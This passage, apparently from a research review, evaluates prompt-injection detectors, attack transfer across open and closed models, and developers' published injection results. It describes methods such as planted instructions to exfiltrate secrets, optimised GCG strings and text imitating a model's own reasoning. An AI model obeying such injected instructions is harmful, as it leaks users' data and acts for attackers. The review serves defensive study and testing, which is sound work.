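| Method | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
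| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was best at separating successful attacks from harmless inputs on both models, and PIShield was best at separating failed ones. A single AUROC for all attacks would hide this difference. On Qwen, where 40% of the attacks succeeded, PIShield's overall AUROC is 0.4 × 0.637 + 0.6 × 0.898, or 0.79, and Attention Tracker's is also 0.79. Adding easily resisted attacks to the test would raise PIShield's overall score and lower Attention Tracker's.

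Gupta and Tembey offer a plausible explanation. A blatant injection produces a strong sign of an attack but is easy for the model to reject. An attack succeeds only if the model uses information from the planted text in its response, and attention weights are more closely related to that process.

The exposure probe fits this account less well. Dong and colleagues designed it, like PIShield, to detect whether an injection is present, yet it detected successful attacks better than failed ones. The researchers suggest this is because it reads the model's state just before the response, but PIShield also reads the end of the prompt. The difference may instead come from the training data, because the exposure probe was trained on AgentDojo runs and PIShield on inputs closer to those in the test.

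An LLM, GPT-5.6-luna, judged the outcome of each response twice, and a further review of doubtful cases decided 645 of the original 4,000. Labelling errors would put attacks in the wrong group and could understate or exaggerate the differences between the two groups. The test also had no tools, so an attack counted as successful if the text of the response followed the planted instruction, for instance by revealing a password, even though no agent sent anything anywhere.

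The choice of attacks may also have affected the results. To get enough successes, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked, all made by adding similar text to the outside material. These account for 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma (41%), so a method could have identified Gemma's successes partly by detecting the added text. On Qwen they account for only 53 of 800, and the methods still divide the same way, so the added text probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Attack length could also matter, since longer planted text may attract more attention whether or not the model obeys it.

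The role probe's result is also only loosely connected to the earlier work, because the probe measured how much the outside text resembled system instructions, whereas Ye and colleagues had measured resemblance to a user's message, or Userness. Userness would have been hard to interpret in this test, since the outside text was part of the user's message.

Gupta and Tembey did not directly compare successful attacks with failed ones, the comparison a defender needs to decide which injections to stop. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained separate attention-based probes to detect the presence of an injection and a breach, meaning that the model follows the injection. Gupta and Tembey report that the presence probe separated attacks from harmless inputs perfectly (AUROC 1.000). Among attacks alone, it predicted which would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953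 for the breach probe.

A detector that perfectly identifies injections can therefore be mediocre at predicting harm. Qin and colleagues also point out that an application rejecting every input with an injection will refuse many documents that the model would have handled correctly. They measure how often a defence blocks attacks that the model would have resisted anyway, which an ordinary false alarm rate leaves out.

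### Probes that recognise the dataset or the layout

A probe can still reach a high AUROC for presence by relying on the wrong feature. Researchers often build a large training set by combining collections of attacks with collections of harmless text, and the collections differ in many ways besides malice. The probe can then succeed by recognising which collection a text came from.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested how well probes work on datasets they weren't trained on, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, including injections, jailbreaks and harmful requests. With the usual random split into training and test data, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained the probe on the others and tested it on the missing one, and the AUROC fell to 0.912. On three other models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

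A separate classifier could identify a text's dataset with 89.1% accuracy from the hidden state and 96.6% from a processed version of it. Several of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so identifying one of these was enough to classify its texts correctly. The drop was even larger, at 12.5 points, in a group of datasets that contain both kinds of text, so datasets with only one kind can't explain all of it.

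Probe performance can also vary widely between models, which averages hide. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, while the one on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. Both models scored above 0.99 on the random division, so a developer who relied on it would not have seen this difference.

Fomin doesn't claim to have proved that dataset shortcuts cause the drop. Removing 14 features identified as shortcuts barely changed the result, possibly because other features carried the same information. Part of the drop may also be an artefact of combining scores from separately trained probes, since a score of 0.7 from one probe may not be equivalent to 0.7 from another.

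Layout can distort a probe's results even within one dataset. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, used 80 recorded web-browsing sessions and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots. They added a banner with a malicious instruction to one screenshot in each session, and their probe separated the altered screenshots from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998.

The researchers then replaced the banner's text and ran the same probe again. The second column compares each replacement with clean screenshots, and the third compares each replacement with the malicious banner.

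| Content of the banner | AUROC against clean screenshots | AUROC of malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle, no text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe responded just as strongly to scrambled characters as to an attack, so the 0.998 is not evidence that it detected malicious meaning. It seems to have learned mainly to detect a banner with text on it. Given the 0.718, meaning may have played some part, but the researchers used only five harmless instructions. With 20 sessions in the test set, the 95% interval for the scrambled banner runs from 0.327 to 0.647, which is too wide to show that the probe treated the scrambled and attack banners alike.

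Li and colleagues also planted attacks in the text of web pages and tool results, where the probe did much worse, with AUROCs of 0.705 and 0.771. A simple classifier that used only four numbers, including the length of the input and how much longer it was than the clean version, scored 1.000 on both. The difference in length was enough to identify every attack, because it was always zero for clean inputs and above zero for inputs with an attack. The classifier's score doesn't show that the probe relied on length, but even a perfect probe score on this test would not have shown that it responded to content.

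### What a convincing probe study needs

The most important control is a set of harmless examples that match the attacks in everything except purpose. For the mail case, these would be ordinary emails containing a request of similar length, tone and position, such as a colleague asking for a document. Li and colleagues recommend at least 20 varied harmless instructions. Gupta and Tembey gave their harmless inputs the same outer format as the attacks, but the two they print, a piece of computer code and a summary of labour law, contain no request to the reader. If the other 998 are similar, a probe could do well just by detecting instructions, which would make it useless for an agent that has to follow legitimate ones.

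Researchers should test the probe on datasets and attack wordings that were not used to train it, choose the layer on a separate set, and compare the probe with simple alternatives. Ye and colleagues made such a comparison in a smaller experiment with 160 prompts in which the system message and the user gave conflicting instructions. The balance between the system and user scores predicted which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow, with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens. A similar comparison on the 1,000 exfiltration attempts, using a classifier based only on the words of the template, would show whether the hidden state improves on predictions made from the text alone.

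Retraining a probe with randomly shuffled labels is a common check, but it doesn't detect reliance on shortcuts. When Li and colleagues did this, the probe's AUROC on the test data fell to 0.492, which shows that the original probe hadn't just memorised its training examples. A probe that relies on a shortcut such as the presence of a banner will also pass this check, because the shortcut exists in both the training and test data.

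Studies should also label separately whether planted text was present, whether the model's reasoning recognised it, and whether the agent complied. The best way to establish compliance is to check the agent's actions with a program, as Ye and colleagues did when they tested whether the secrets had been uploaded. Studies should calculate confidence intervals using each run, not each turn, as the unit.

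Showing that a direction in the hidden state affects a model's behavior requires intervening on it and comparing the result with control interventions. *CounterSteer* found a direction that cleanly separated new attacks from other inputs, but steering along it left the attack success rate unchanged at about 30%. The direction apparently reflected the model's decision without helping to produce it. Control interventions show whether an effect comes from the chosen direction or from disturbing the model at all. In *Readable Before Actionable*, patches in a random direction or at the wrong position led to successful attacks in only 5.6% to 7.5% of runs where the model had originally resisted the attack.

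A probe meant as a defence should be tested against attackers who can adapt to it. Dong and colleagues' probes kept AUROCs of 0.992 or higher when a language model rewrote the attacks until they fooled the agent, but the researchers note that no attack was optimised against the probes themselves. In Qin and colleagues' tests, some attackers had access to the probes' scores, which is closer to the standard that Nasr and colleagues applied to the twelve published defences.

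## Whether results carry over to closed models

Many widely used agents run on closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, whose hidden states only their developers can read. Outside researchers therefore have to study hidden states in open-weight models. A role probe trained on gpt-oss-20b gives no direct evidence about GPT-5, which outside researchers have to judge by how it behaves under attack.

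In the mail case, an attacker might find an email that gets an assistant built on an open-weight model to forward the budget. Someone might then claim that the same email works on a closed model, that other emails written the same way work on it, or that the same internal mechanism causes both models to follow the instructions. Researchers may call any of these "transfer", but each claim needs different evidence.

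| Claim about two models | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The same attack works on both | The identical text run on both models several times, compared with the attacker's bare request |
| The same kind of attack works on both | New texts written for the other model by the same method, compared with texts that lack the method's main feature |
| The attack works for the same internal reason | Measurements of hidden states in both models, and interventions on those states that change the success rate as predicted |

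A text can fail on a closed model even though a new text of the same kind would succeed. The same text can also succeed on two models for different reasons. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), a study of jailbreaks, reports that attacks on a model's input can transfer to other models, but attacks on its internal representations do not. Two models can therefore apparently be vulnerable to the same text but represent it differently.

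Another jailbreak study, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), used statistics and interventions on models' internal activations to look for the causes of transfer. Outsiders can't intervene on a closed model's activations, so they can test only the two claims about behaviour.

### Strings optimised on a small open-weight model

Hofer and colleagues took attacks made on Qwen3-4B and ran them unchanged on seven other models. The attacks came from GCG, which surrounds the attacker's request with short strings of mostly meaningless tokens. The test used 20 AgentDojo task pairs where GCG had succeeded at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B, with four versions of each attack and six runs of each version.

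| Model | Success, text made for one task | Success, reusable text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

The source rates are so high because the researchers left out cases where the attack failed on Qwen3-4B. Across all 80 task pairs, GCG succeeded only 23% to 24% of the time. Leaving out failures is reasonable, since a real attacker would also discard texts that didn't work on a practice model, but it can exaggerate the drop from one model to the next. With six runs per text, an attack that rarely works can be included because of one lucky success, and it would probably do worse in a rerun on Qwen3-4B itself.

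The rates on the larger Qwen models also include some attacks that would have succeeded without the optimised strings, because the text contains the attacker's request in plain English and agents sometimes obey a plain request. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) reports an 11.2% success rate for a bare instruction on Qwen3-4B. Measuring how much the strings add on Qwen3-32B would require subtracting the bare instruction's success rate on Qwen3-32B for the same 20 pairs.

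Hofer and colleagues conclude that these attacks are largely specific to a model family. The design can't fully support this, because the Qwen targets were all open-weight and the other targets were all closed models from leading developers. The strings may have failed on GPT-5 because it belongs to another family, or because it resists most attacks. Testing open-weight models from other families, such as Llama or Gemma, would help separate the two explanations. The researchers also suggest that Gemini 2.5 Flash may have more in common with Qwen than the other closed models do. However, its 7.7% comes from only four reusable strings, so a single effective string could account for most of it.

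TAP, the black-box search, had some success when it attacked GPT-5 directly, so the low transfer rates don't show that GPT-5 is safe from automated attacks. The transfer test left out TAP's texts, which are in ordinary language and might carry over better than meaningless tokens. It also left out strings optimised on several source models at once, which the researchers say could raise the rates outside the Qwen family.

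TAP's results also show that different kinds of attack can work on different models. On Qwen3-4B, texts that claimed authority over the agent often succeeded on the first attempt. Such texts mostly failed on GPT-5, where the successful ones looked like ordinary content for the task or presented the attacker's action as a step needed to complete the user's request.

### Attacks from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

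Attacks written by people carried over much more often, at least from some models. After the Arena, Dziemian and colleagues selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, for a total of 2,679. They replayed these on all 13 competition models and on two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without thinking. Models that can't read images received only the 2,449 attacks that don't require images.

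| Model the attacks had originally beaten | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% when rerun | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

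Attacks that worked on a resistant model usually worked on weaker ones too, but attacks rarely transferred in the other direction. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the attacks on Opus exploit a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions, while those on weaker models rely on simpler tricks.

The selection of attacks could produce much of this pattern without any difference in mechanism. Only about one attempt in 200 succeeded on Opus, compared with about one in 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the attacks that succeeded on Opus had passed a much harder test. Even if attacks differed only in strength and models only in resistance, the strongest attacks would work on nearly every model and weak ones would fail on Opus.

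The scenarios also differ, because participants broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 main scenarios, and the 44 attacks credited to it presumably come mostly from those. If these scenarios are easy to attack on any model, the 44% to 81% range partly measures the scenarios. Comparing attacks from different source models within the same scenario would remove this problem. Participants could also develop a text on one model and move it to another, so some attacks credited to Opus may have started as attacks on a weaker model.

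Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL failed in all 276 attempts on Opus, but the average attempt on Opus in the competition succeeded only 0.5% of the time. At that rate, 276 independent attempts would produce 1.4 successes on average, and none at all about 25% of the time. The result shows that a text that beats Qwen3 VL isn't likely to beat Opus, but not that it does worse on Opus than an average attempt.

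Selection also affects each target's average attack success rate, because the benchmark includes attacks chosen for beating that target. Opus had the lowest average, at 2.5%, or about 67 successes. At least 22 of these came from the 44 attacks that had already beaten it, so the attacks chosen for beating other models succeeded against Opus at most 1.7% of the time.

Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of the attacks from Gray Swan's earlier competition also worked on other models, a similarly wide range. These figures, too, describe attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model, so they are much higher than the chance that a newly written attack will work.

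### The 95 public attacks

The Arena's public set of 95 attacks is a poor guide to whether attacks transfer to closed models. The organisers released only texts that had failed on every closed model, so the success rate on those models is zero by definition. Hofer and colleagues cite the 95 failures as support for their finding that attacks on open-weight models don't carry over, but selecting texts this way would produce the same result even if many other attacks did carry over.

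The rest of the benchmark suggests that many attacks do carry over to closed models. The benchmark contains 276 attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL. If the organisers released every attack that failed on all the closed models, the other 181, about two-thirds, each worked on at least one.

If none of the 95 attacks succeeds against a new closed model, its developer learns very little, because every earlier closed model in the study would have got the same score, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did worst in the competition. The set is more useful for studying open-weight models, but even a few successes against a closed model could show that it is unusually weak.

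### Attacks developed on closed models

An attacker can also practise on one closed model and attack another. Chen and colleagues did this with texts from an automated attacker that had practised on GPT-5-nano. In one test, which paired a single attacker goal with each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, the texts succeeded 45.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, 7.9% on GPT-4.1-nano, 2.5% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

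In a further test on eight task pairs from all four AgentDojo environments, the attack success rate was 55.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 10.0% on GPT-5-nano, the source model. The rate on the same Gemini model had been close to zero on the earlier tasks. Eight pairs are too few for a reliable average, but the difference shows that a single number can misrepresent transfer between two models. The attacks also cut the share of user tasks Gemini completed from 50.0% to 6.7%, so a user would probably have noticed something wrong.

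In the most recent study, *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small attacker model against GPT-5.6 Terra and then used it, without further training, on six other models. The attacker wrote ten new texts for each of AgentDyn's 560 cases. The table compares the results with those on Terra.

| Target | Success per text | At least one of ten succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (used in training) | 18.3% | 45.0% |
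| GPT-6 Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD (trained to resist injection) | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |

AgentDyn's standard template succeeded in 3.6% of cases on the SecOPD model and in none on the other five new targets. A developer who used only the template would have concluded that these five were completely resistant.

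These results support the claim that the same kind of attack works on several models, including closed ones. They don't test whether the same text works on different models, because the attacker wrote new texts for each case. Success rates also differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On GPT-6 Luna, at least one of ten texts succeeded in 80.0% of the GitHub cases but only 15.0% of the shopping cases. The attacker had trained on the GitHub cases, so the shopping result is a better guide to how well it would do when both the model and the tasks are new.

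An attacker that succeeded against a weak model again did poorly against a strong one. It had first trained on GPT-4o-mini, and even after further training on GPT-5.6 Luna, it broke only 1.4% of cases on Luna within ten tries. Together with the Arena's results, this suggests that a test based on attacks from a weak open-weight model will underestimate the risk to a resistant closed one.

### Imitating a model's reasoning

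For their most direct test on closed models, Ye and colleagues used much the same task as in their exfiltration experiment on gpt-oss-20b. They made two versions of each of 100 Wikipedia pages. In one, they inserted only the command to upload the file of secrets, written as if it came from the user. In the other, they also inserted a paragraph that imitated the model's reasoning and concluded that the upload was allowed. The user's request warned the agent not to carry out malicious commands in the page.

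The plain command succeeded 0% to 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26% of the time. With the imitated reasoning, the rate was 56% to 70% on all of them. An LLM judge counted any attempt to send the file as a success, whether or not the upload worked. With 100 pages per model, each rate is uncertain by about ten percentage points. The rise from almost zero is too large to be due to chance, though the models' order within the 56% to 70% range could easily be.

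The result fits the researchers' account of role confusion. If a model identifies its own reasoning by style, it should give text in that style the same authority, even when the text arrives in a tool result. Their jailbreak experiment on several of OpenAI's open-weight and closed models adds some support, because the style seemed to matter more than the argument. Attacks that imitated the model's reasoning succeeded 63% of the time with plausible arguments and 60% with absurd ones, such as the colour of the user's shirt. Success fell sharply when the researchers kept the argument but removed the imitation.

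But the agent experiment had only two versions of each page, and the added paragraph changed the style, made the text longer, and gave a justification. To isolate the effect of style, the experiment needed a third version with the same justification in a neutral style. The jailbreak experiment had this control, but its results may not apply to agents reading web pages.

Even with that control, the test couldn't confirm the mechanism in a closed model. GPT-5 might represent the planted paragraph as its own reasoning. It might instead recognise the paragraph as outside text and find it persuasive, or its safety training might not have included attacks in this format. All three would produce the same rise in attack success. The steering experiment in *CounterSteer* gave different results on gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. If the cause can differ between these two open-weight models, similar behaviour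 in GPT-5 isn't enough to show that the cause is the same.

The closed models in this study also came from a single developer. Ye and colleagues tried the jailbreak version on three other model families, and it succeeded 92% of the time on GLM-4.6, 84% on Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% on MiniMax-M2. These results broaden the evidence for this kind of attack, but all three families are open-weight. The Arena includes closed models from several developers, and imitated reasoning was among the most successful strategies there against both GPT and Claude models. However, the strategy's overall success rate was only 4.3%, compared with an average of 3.2% for all attempts.

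*I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) tested planted text written in the style of the target's own reasoning on current open-weight models, including GLM-5.3 and MiniMax-M2.5. This text succeeded up to 50% of the time, while the same goals in a user's voice never succeeded. The attack depends on matching the particular model's style, so the method may work on many models even if a text written for one of them fails on the others. In the Arena's replays, imitated reasoning worked on 27% of attempts, slightly below the roughly 30% for the best strategies. Dziemian and colleagues think differences in how models format their reasoning may explain the gap.

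The 56% to 70% rates are probably out of date for newer OpenAI models. gmagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red* reports that OpenAI's automated attacker found a similar attack and that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against it. A lower rate on GPT-5.6 wouldn't establish the mechanism either, because the model might have become better at tracking the source of text or might only have learned to recognise this attack pattern.

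Outsiders could still strengthen the behavioural evidence by measuring Userness for each of the 212 templates on gpt-oss-20b, predicting from those scores which templates will succeed on GPT-5, and then running the templates on GPT-5. Accurate predictions would be harder to explain by coincidence than a single rise in success, particularly if they did better than predictions based on the templates' words alone. But showing that the same internal state causes the behaviour would require OpenAI, or someone with its permission, to intervene on GPT-5's hidden states.

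### Choosing models to test

Because attacks transfer so unevenly between models, the choice of models can determine a study's findings. A study of internal mechanisms has to include open-weight models, and its results apply most directly to those. To learn about a closed model, researchers can reasonably use an open-weight model from the same developer as a stand-in, such as gpt-oss for GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues' results on Qwen give some reason to expect attacks to carry over within a family, although they didn't test transfer from a developer's open-weight models to its closed ones.

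A model's size only weakly predicts its resistance to prompt injection. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) found that security doesn't rise steadily with size within open-weight families. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) found modest gains from size when models used reasoning, mostly between the smallest models and the next size up. Many white-box studies use only very small models to limit costs, so they may miss how the rest of the family behaves.

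Reasoning has a more consistent effect. Both studies found it generally makes models more secure, although *Breaking Agent Backbones* found the opposite for two very small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5-nano. In the Arena's replays, attacks succeeded 30% of the time on Kimi K2 with thinking and 35% without it. The real difference may be larger, because 211 of the attacks had been selected because they succeeded against the thinking version, and none had been selected for success against the other version. Attackers can also imitate the style of a model's reasoning, so the benefit may not hold against every kind of attack. Researchers should at least report the reasoning setting. Hofer and colleagues ran GPT-5 at medium reasoning, while Ye and colleagues used the maximum, which makes their results for the same model hard to compare.

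A closed model can also come with protection that outsiders can't see. *Breaking Agent Backbones* ranks closed models as more secure overall, but cautions that they often include extra safeguards, whereas researchers run open-weight models without them. Chen and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 through OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models. OpenRouter's version had an additional filter from Amazon, which probably explains part of the model's low attack success rate of 12.6%. The same model might have no such filter when used through a different service.

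Developers can change a closed model or its filters without changing the name that customers use, so a study may be impossible to repeat a month later. Researchers can reduce the problem by recording the exact version, the date and the service they used, and by rerunning a small fixed set of cases to detect changes. With an open-weight model, they can keep a copy and test it again years later.

Announced model updates also make results out of date quickly, though not always completely. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often on a direct injection benchmark as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier (The Hacker News, 2026). On the Arena's attacks, the success rate was 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark included 344 attacks chosen because they had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have inflated that model's rate. But even if all 344 had worked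 on it again, its rate on the remaining attacks would have been about 37%, so most of the improvement is real. Meta also reported that Muse Spark 1.3 resisted attacks better than version 1.2. But when Yin and colleagues trained their attacker further on version 1.2, it succeeded within ten tries in 82.3% of cases on that version and 73.9% on version 1.3.

A low transfer rate on a weak model may mean that the model can't carry out the attacker's task, which researchers can check by attacking it directly. In the banking test by Chen and colleagues, transferred texts succeeded just 7.9% of the time against GPT-4.1-nano, which completed only 26.7% of the user's tasks without an attack. Texts made specifically for that model succeeded in 97.7% of AgentDojo's banking cases, so it could carry out such tasks, and the low rate reflects a failure of transfer.

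Models that ask before acting can also be hard to test. GPT-5 often asked first in Hofer and colleagues' tests, and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for clarification so consistently that Chen and colleagues couldn't test it properly in AgentDojo.

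## Developers' published tests and attacks on deployed products

A developer testing its own closed model knows which version it is attacking and can switch the surrounding filters on and off. Outside researchers usually have neither advantage. Developers publish some of their results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe how the developer tested it. These are often the most recent results for a model, but test conditions differ so much that many of the results can't be compared.

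### Claude in different settings

Anthropic reports results separately for different kinds of work. The table shows figures from the system cards for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Opus 4.8, as reported in separate VentureBeat articles.

| Model and kind of work | Tries | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | – |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | – |
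| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |

Opus 4.8's higher figure for prompt injection in coding tasks could reflect either a weaker model or a stronger attacker. The figure comes from Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan that adapts to its target. Separating the two explanations would require running the same attacker on both the older and newer models.

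Safeguards cut the single-try attack success rate for Opus 4.8 by 70%, but they cut the rate for Opus 4.6 after 200 tries by only 27%. The models and tasks differ, but some gap of this kind is to be expected. If one try has a 3% chance of success and a filter stops 70% of attacks, the chance per try falls to 0.9%. Over 200 independent tries, the chance of at least one success falls only from nearly 100% to 84%.

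The graphical-interface test may also have been very small. The figures 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, although a multiple of 14 would fit too. If there were 14 scenarios, the safeguards protected only three more of them, and the 95% interval around the 57.1% runs from about 29% to 82%.

To test web browsing, Anthropic had professional red-teamers attack Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments kept out of training. VentureBeat's headline gives the result as 31% before safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 24 July, covers the next model, Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that model's browser result as 0% across 129 scenarios.

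Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios. The result would be stronger evidence if people had written new attacks against Opus 5 than if Anthropic had reused attacks written for earlier models, which often fail on a model they weren't made for. The Decoder says the near-immunity applies to Anthropic's own software, so a company that builds a different browser agent on Opus 5 might not get the same result.

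On a general injection test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. The test and the number of attempts are the same, so this is reasonable evidence of improvement. Neither figure can be compared with the 63% that The Decoder reported for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts, because that came from an older benchmark, on which rates for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached 92%.

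Smaller models have also improved. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports progress for Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. One such task is sorting incoming mail, which exposes a model to a lot of text from strangers.

### Better with web pages, worse with pasted text

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection evaluation in the document, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the weakness involves text that users paste into the conversation themselves. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists the handling of pasted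 text among the ways the model behaves differently from Opus 5.

In the mail case, this would affect a user who copies a suspicious message into the chat and asks what it means, because the attacker's words then arrive under the user marker instead of the tool marker. A model that has learned to give less weight to instructions in tool results and more to those from its user could become safer when a tool returns the message and less safe when the user pastes it, although Anthropic may have a different explanation.

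Attacks in pasted text are hard for the model to handle because people often paste in a colleague's instructions that they want it to carry out. A rule to ignore all pasted instructions would therefore make it less useful. Most agent benchmarks plant their attacks in tool results, so they would not measure vulnerability to attacks in pasted text.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 also depend on how the attack arrives. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the model rarely failed when attackers typed directly into the chat, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. A company choosing a mail assistant needs the second result because the assistant will read messages from outside the company.

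Wallace and colleagues add that OpenAI's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations, meaning that the models do so well that the tests no longer reveal much about their remaining weaknesses. OpenAI gives this as one reason for training its own attacker, GPT-Red.

In Google DeepMind's swarm experiment, Gemini 4 Argon successfully attacked copies of itself in 34% of scenarios. Opus 5's 2.0% result came from a test that used a different attacker, different tasks and far fewer attempts, so the two results don't show which model is more resistant.

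### Four kinds of test for one model

In November 2026, Reflection published unusually detailed results for Beam, its first open-weight model. The company ran two tests itself, hired Gray Swan for a third, and entered Beam in public competitions.

Both in-house tests used Mirror, Reflection's agent software. MirrorDojo, based on AgentDojo, has 949 attacked runs, and MirrorDyn, based on AgentDyn, has 560. Reflection kept the original tasks, tools and programmatic checks. Every run used AgentDojo's standard attack text, with no revision or second attempt.

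The researchers ran each test with and without a short policy in the agent's instructions. Under the policy, the agent should treat tool results as data and ignore any instructions in them. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | MirrorDojo, no policy | MirrorDojo, policy | MirrorDyn, no policy | MirrorDyn, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
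| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |

The policy helped every model that had much room to improve, with little loss of usefulness. Without an attack, Beam's completion rate fell by one percentage point on MirrorDojo and rose by 1.7 points, or one task out of 60, on MirrorDyn. AgentDyn's tasks require the agent to follow helpful instructions from outside text, so its design would suggest a worse result, but the models apparently didn't apply the policy literally.

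Reflection limits its claim to one fixed attack and doesn't extend it to attackers who adapt to the model or the policy. This limit is important because Kimi K3 looks almost perfect in the table, yet every attacking model in Google DeepMind's experiment broke it in more than 90% of scenarios within 150 tries. Reflection has also published the full policy, so an attacker can read it.

The agent software may have affected the scores too. Yin and colleagues found that the standard text never succeeded against DeepSeek-v4-flash in AgentDyn's 560 cases, while Reflection reports a 10.0% success rate against DeepSeek V4 Flash in Mirror. The two teams may have used different versions of the model or different reasoning settings. Mirror also shortens tool results to 2,000 characters and runs the whole agent loop differently, and Reflection warns against comparing its scores with published AgentDojo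 and AgentDyn results.

For the third test, Gray Swan ran Shade against Beam in 85 recorded agent sessions involving coding and personal assistance. Shade could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Each injection point had to be somewhere an outsider could reasonably write and had to allow text of any length. The agent also had to be able to achieve the attacker's goal in a single turn.

Individual attempts rarely worked, but Reflection concludes that a persistent automated search could still find a working attack in most scenarios. This conclusion covers injection together with three other areas, including cyberattacks and influence operations. The company notes that Shade deliberately explores many unproductive ideas, so its success rate per attempt is a poor measure of whether a model can be broken at all.

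Gray Swan had trained Shade's injection attacker against Claude models, so it may be better at finding weaknesses in Claude than in Beam. That would make Beam look safer by comparison. Replaying a recorded session on a different model can also produce odd behaviour. For both reasons, Reflection advises caution in comparing models on this test.

Gray Swan's tests of whether Beam takes improper shortcuts included another injection, an instruction to send data out that appeared in documentation Beam read. Beam did not follow the instruction in any of the five runs, but five runs are far too few to establish safety.

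Gray Swan's three-week contest, which also includes Beam, could show how much the protections in finished products add. None of the tests of Beam in Mirror or in Gray Swan's software can show this.

### Tests by security companies

In *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor tested 22 models, including Beam, on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The tasks come from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. PromptArmor's software adds attacks modelled on ones its threat researchers had found in real products. The attackers' goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and manipulating systems without permission.

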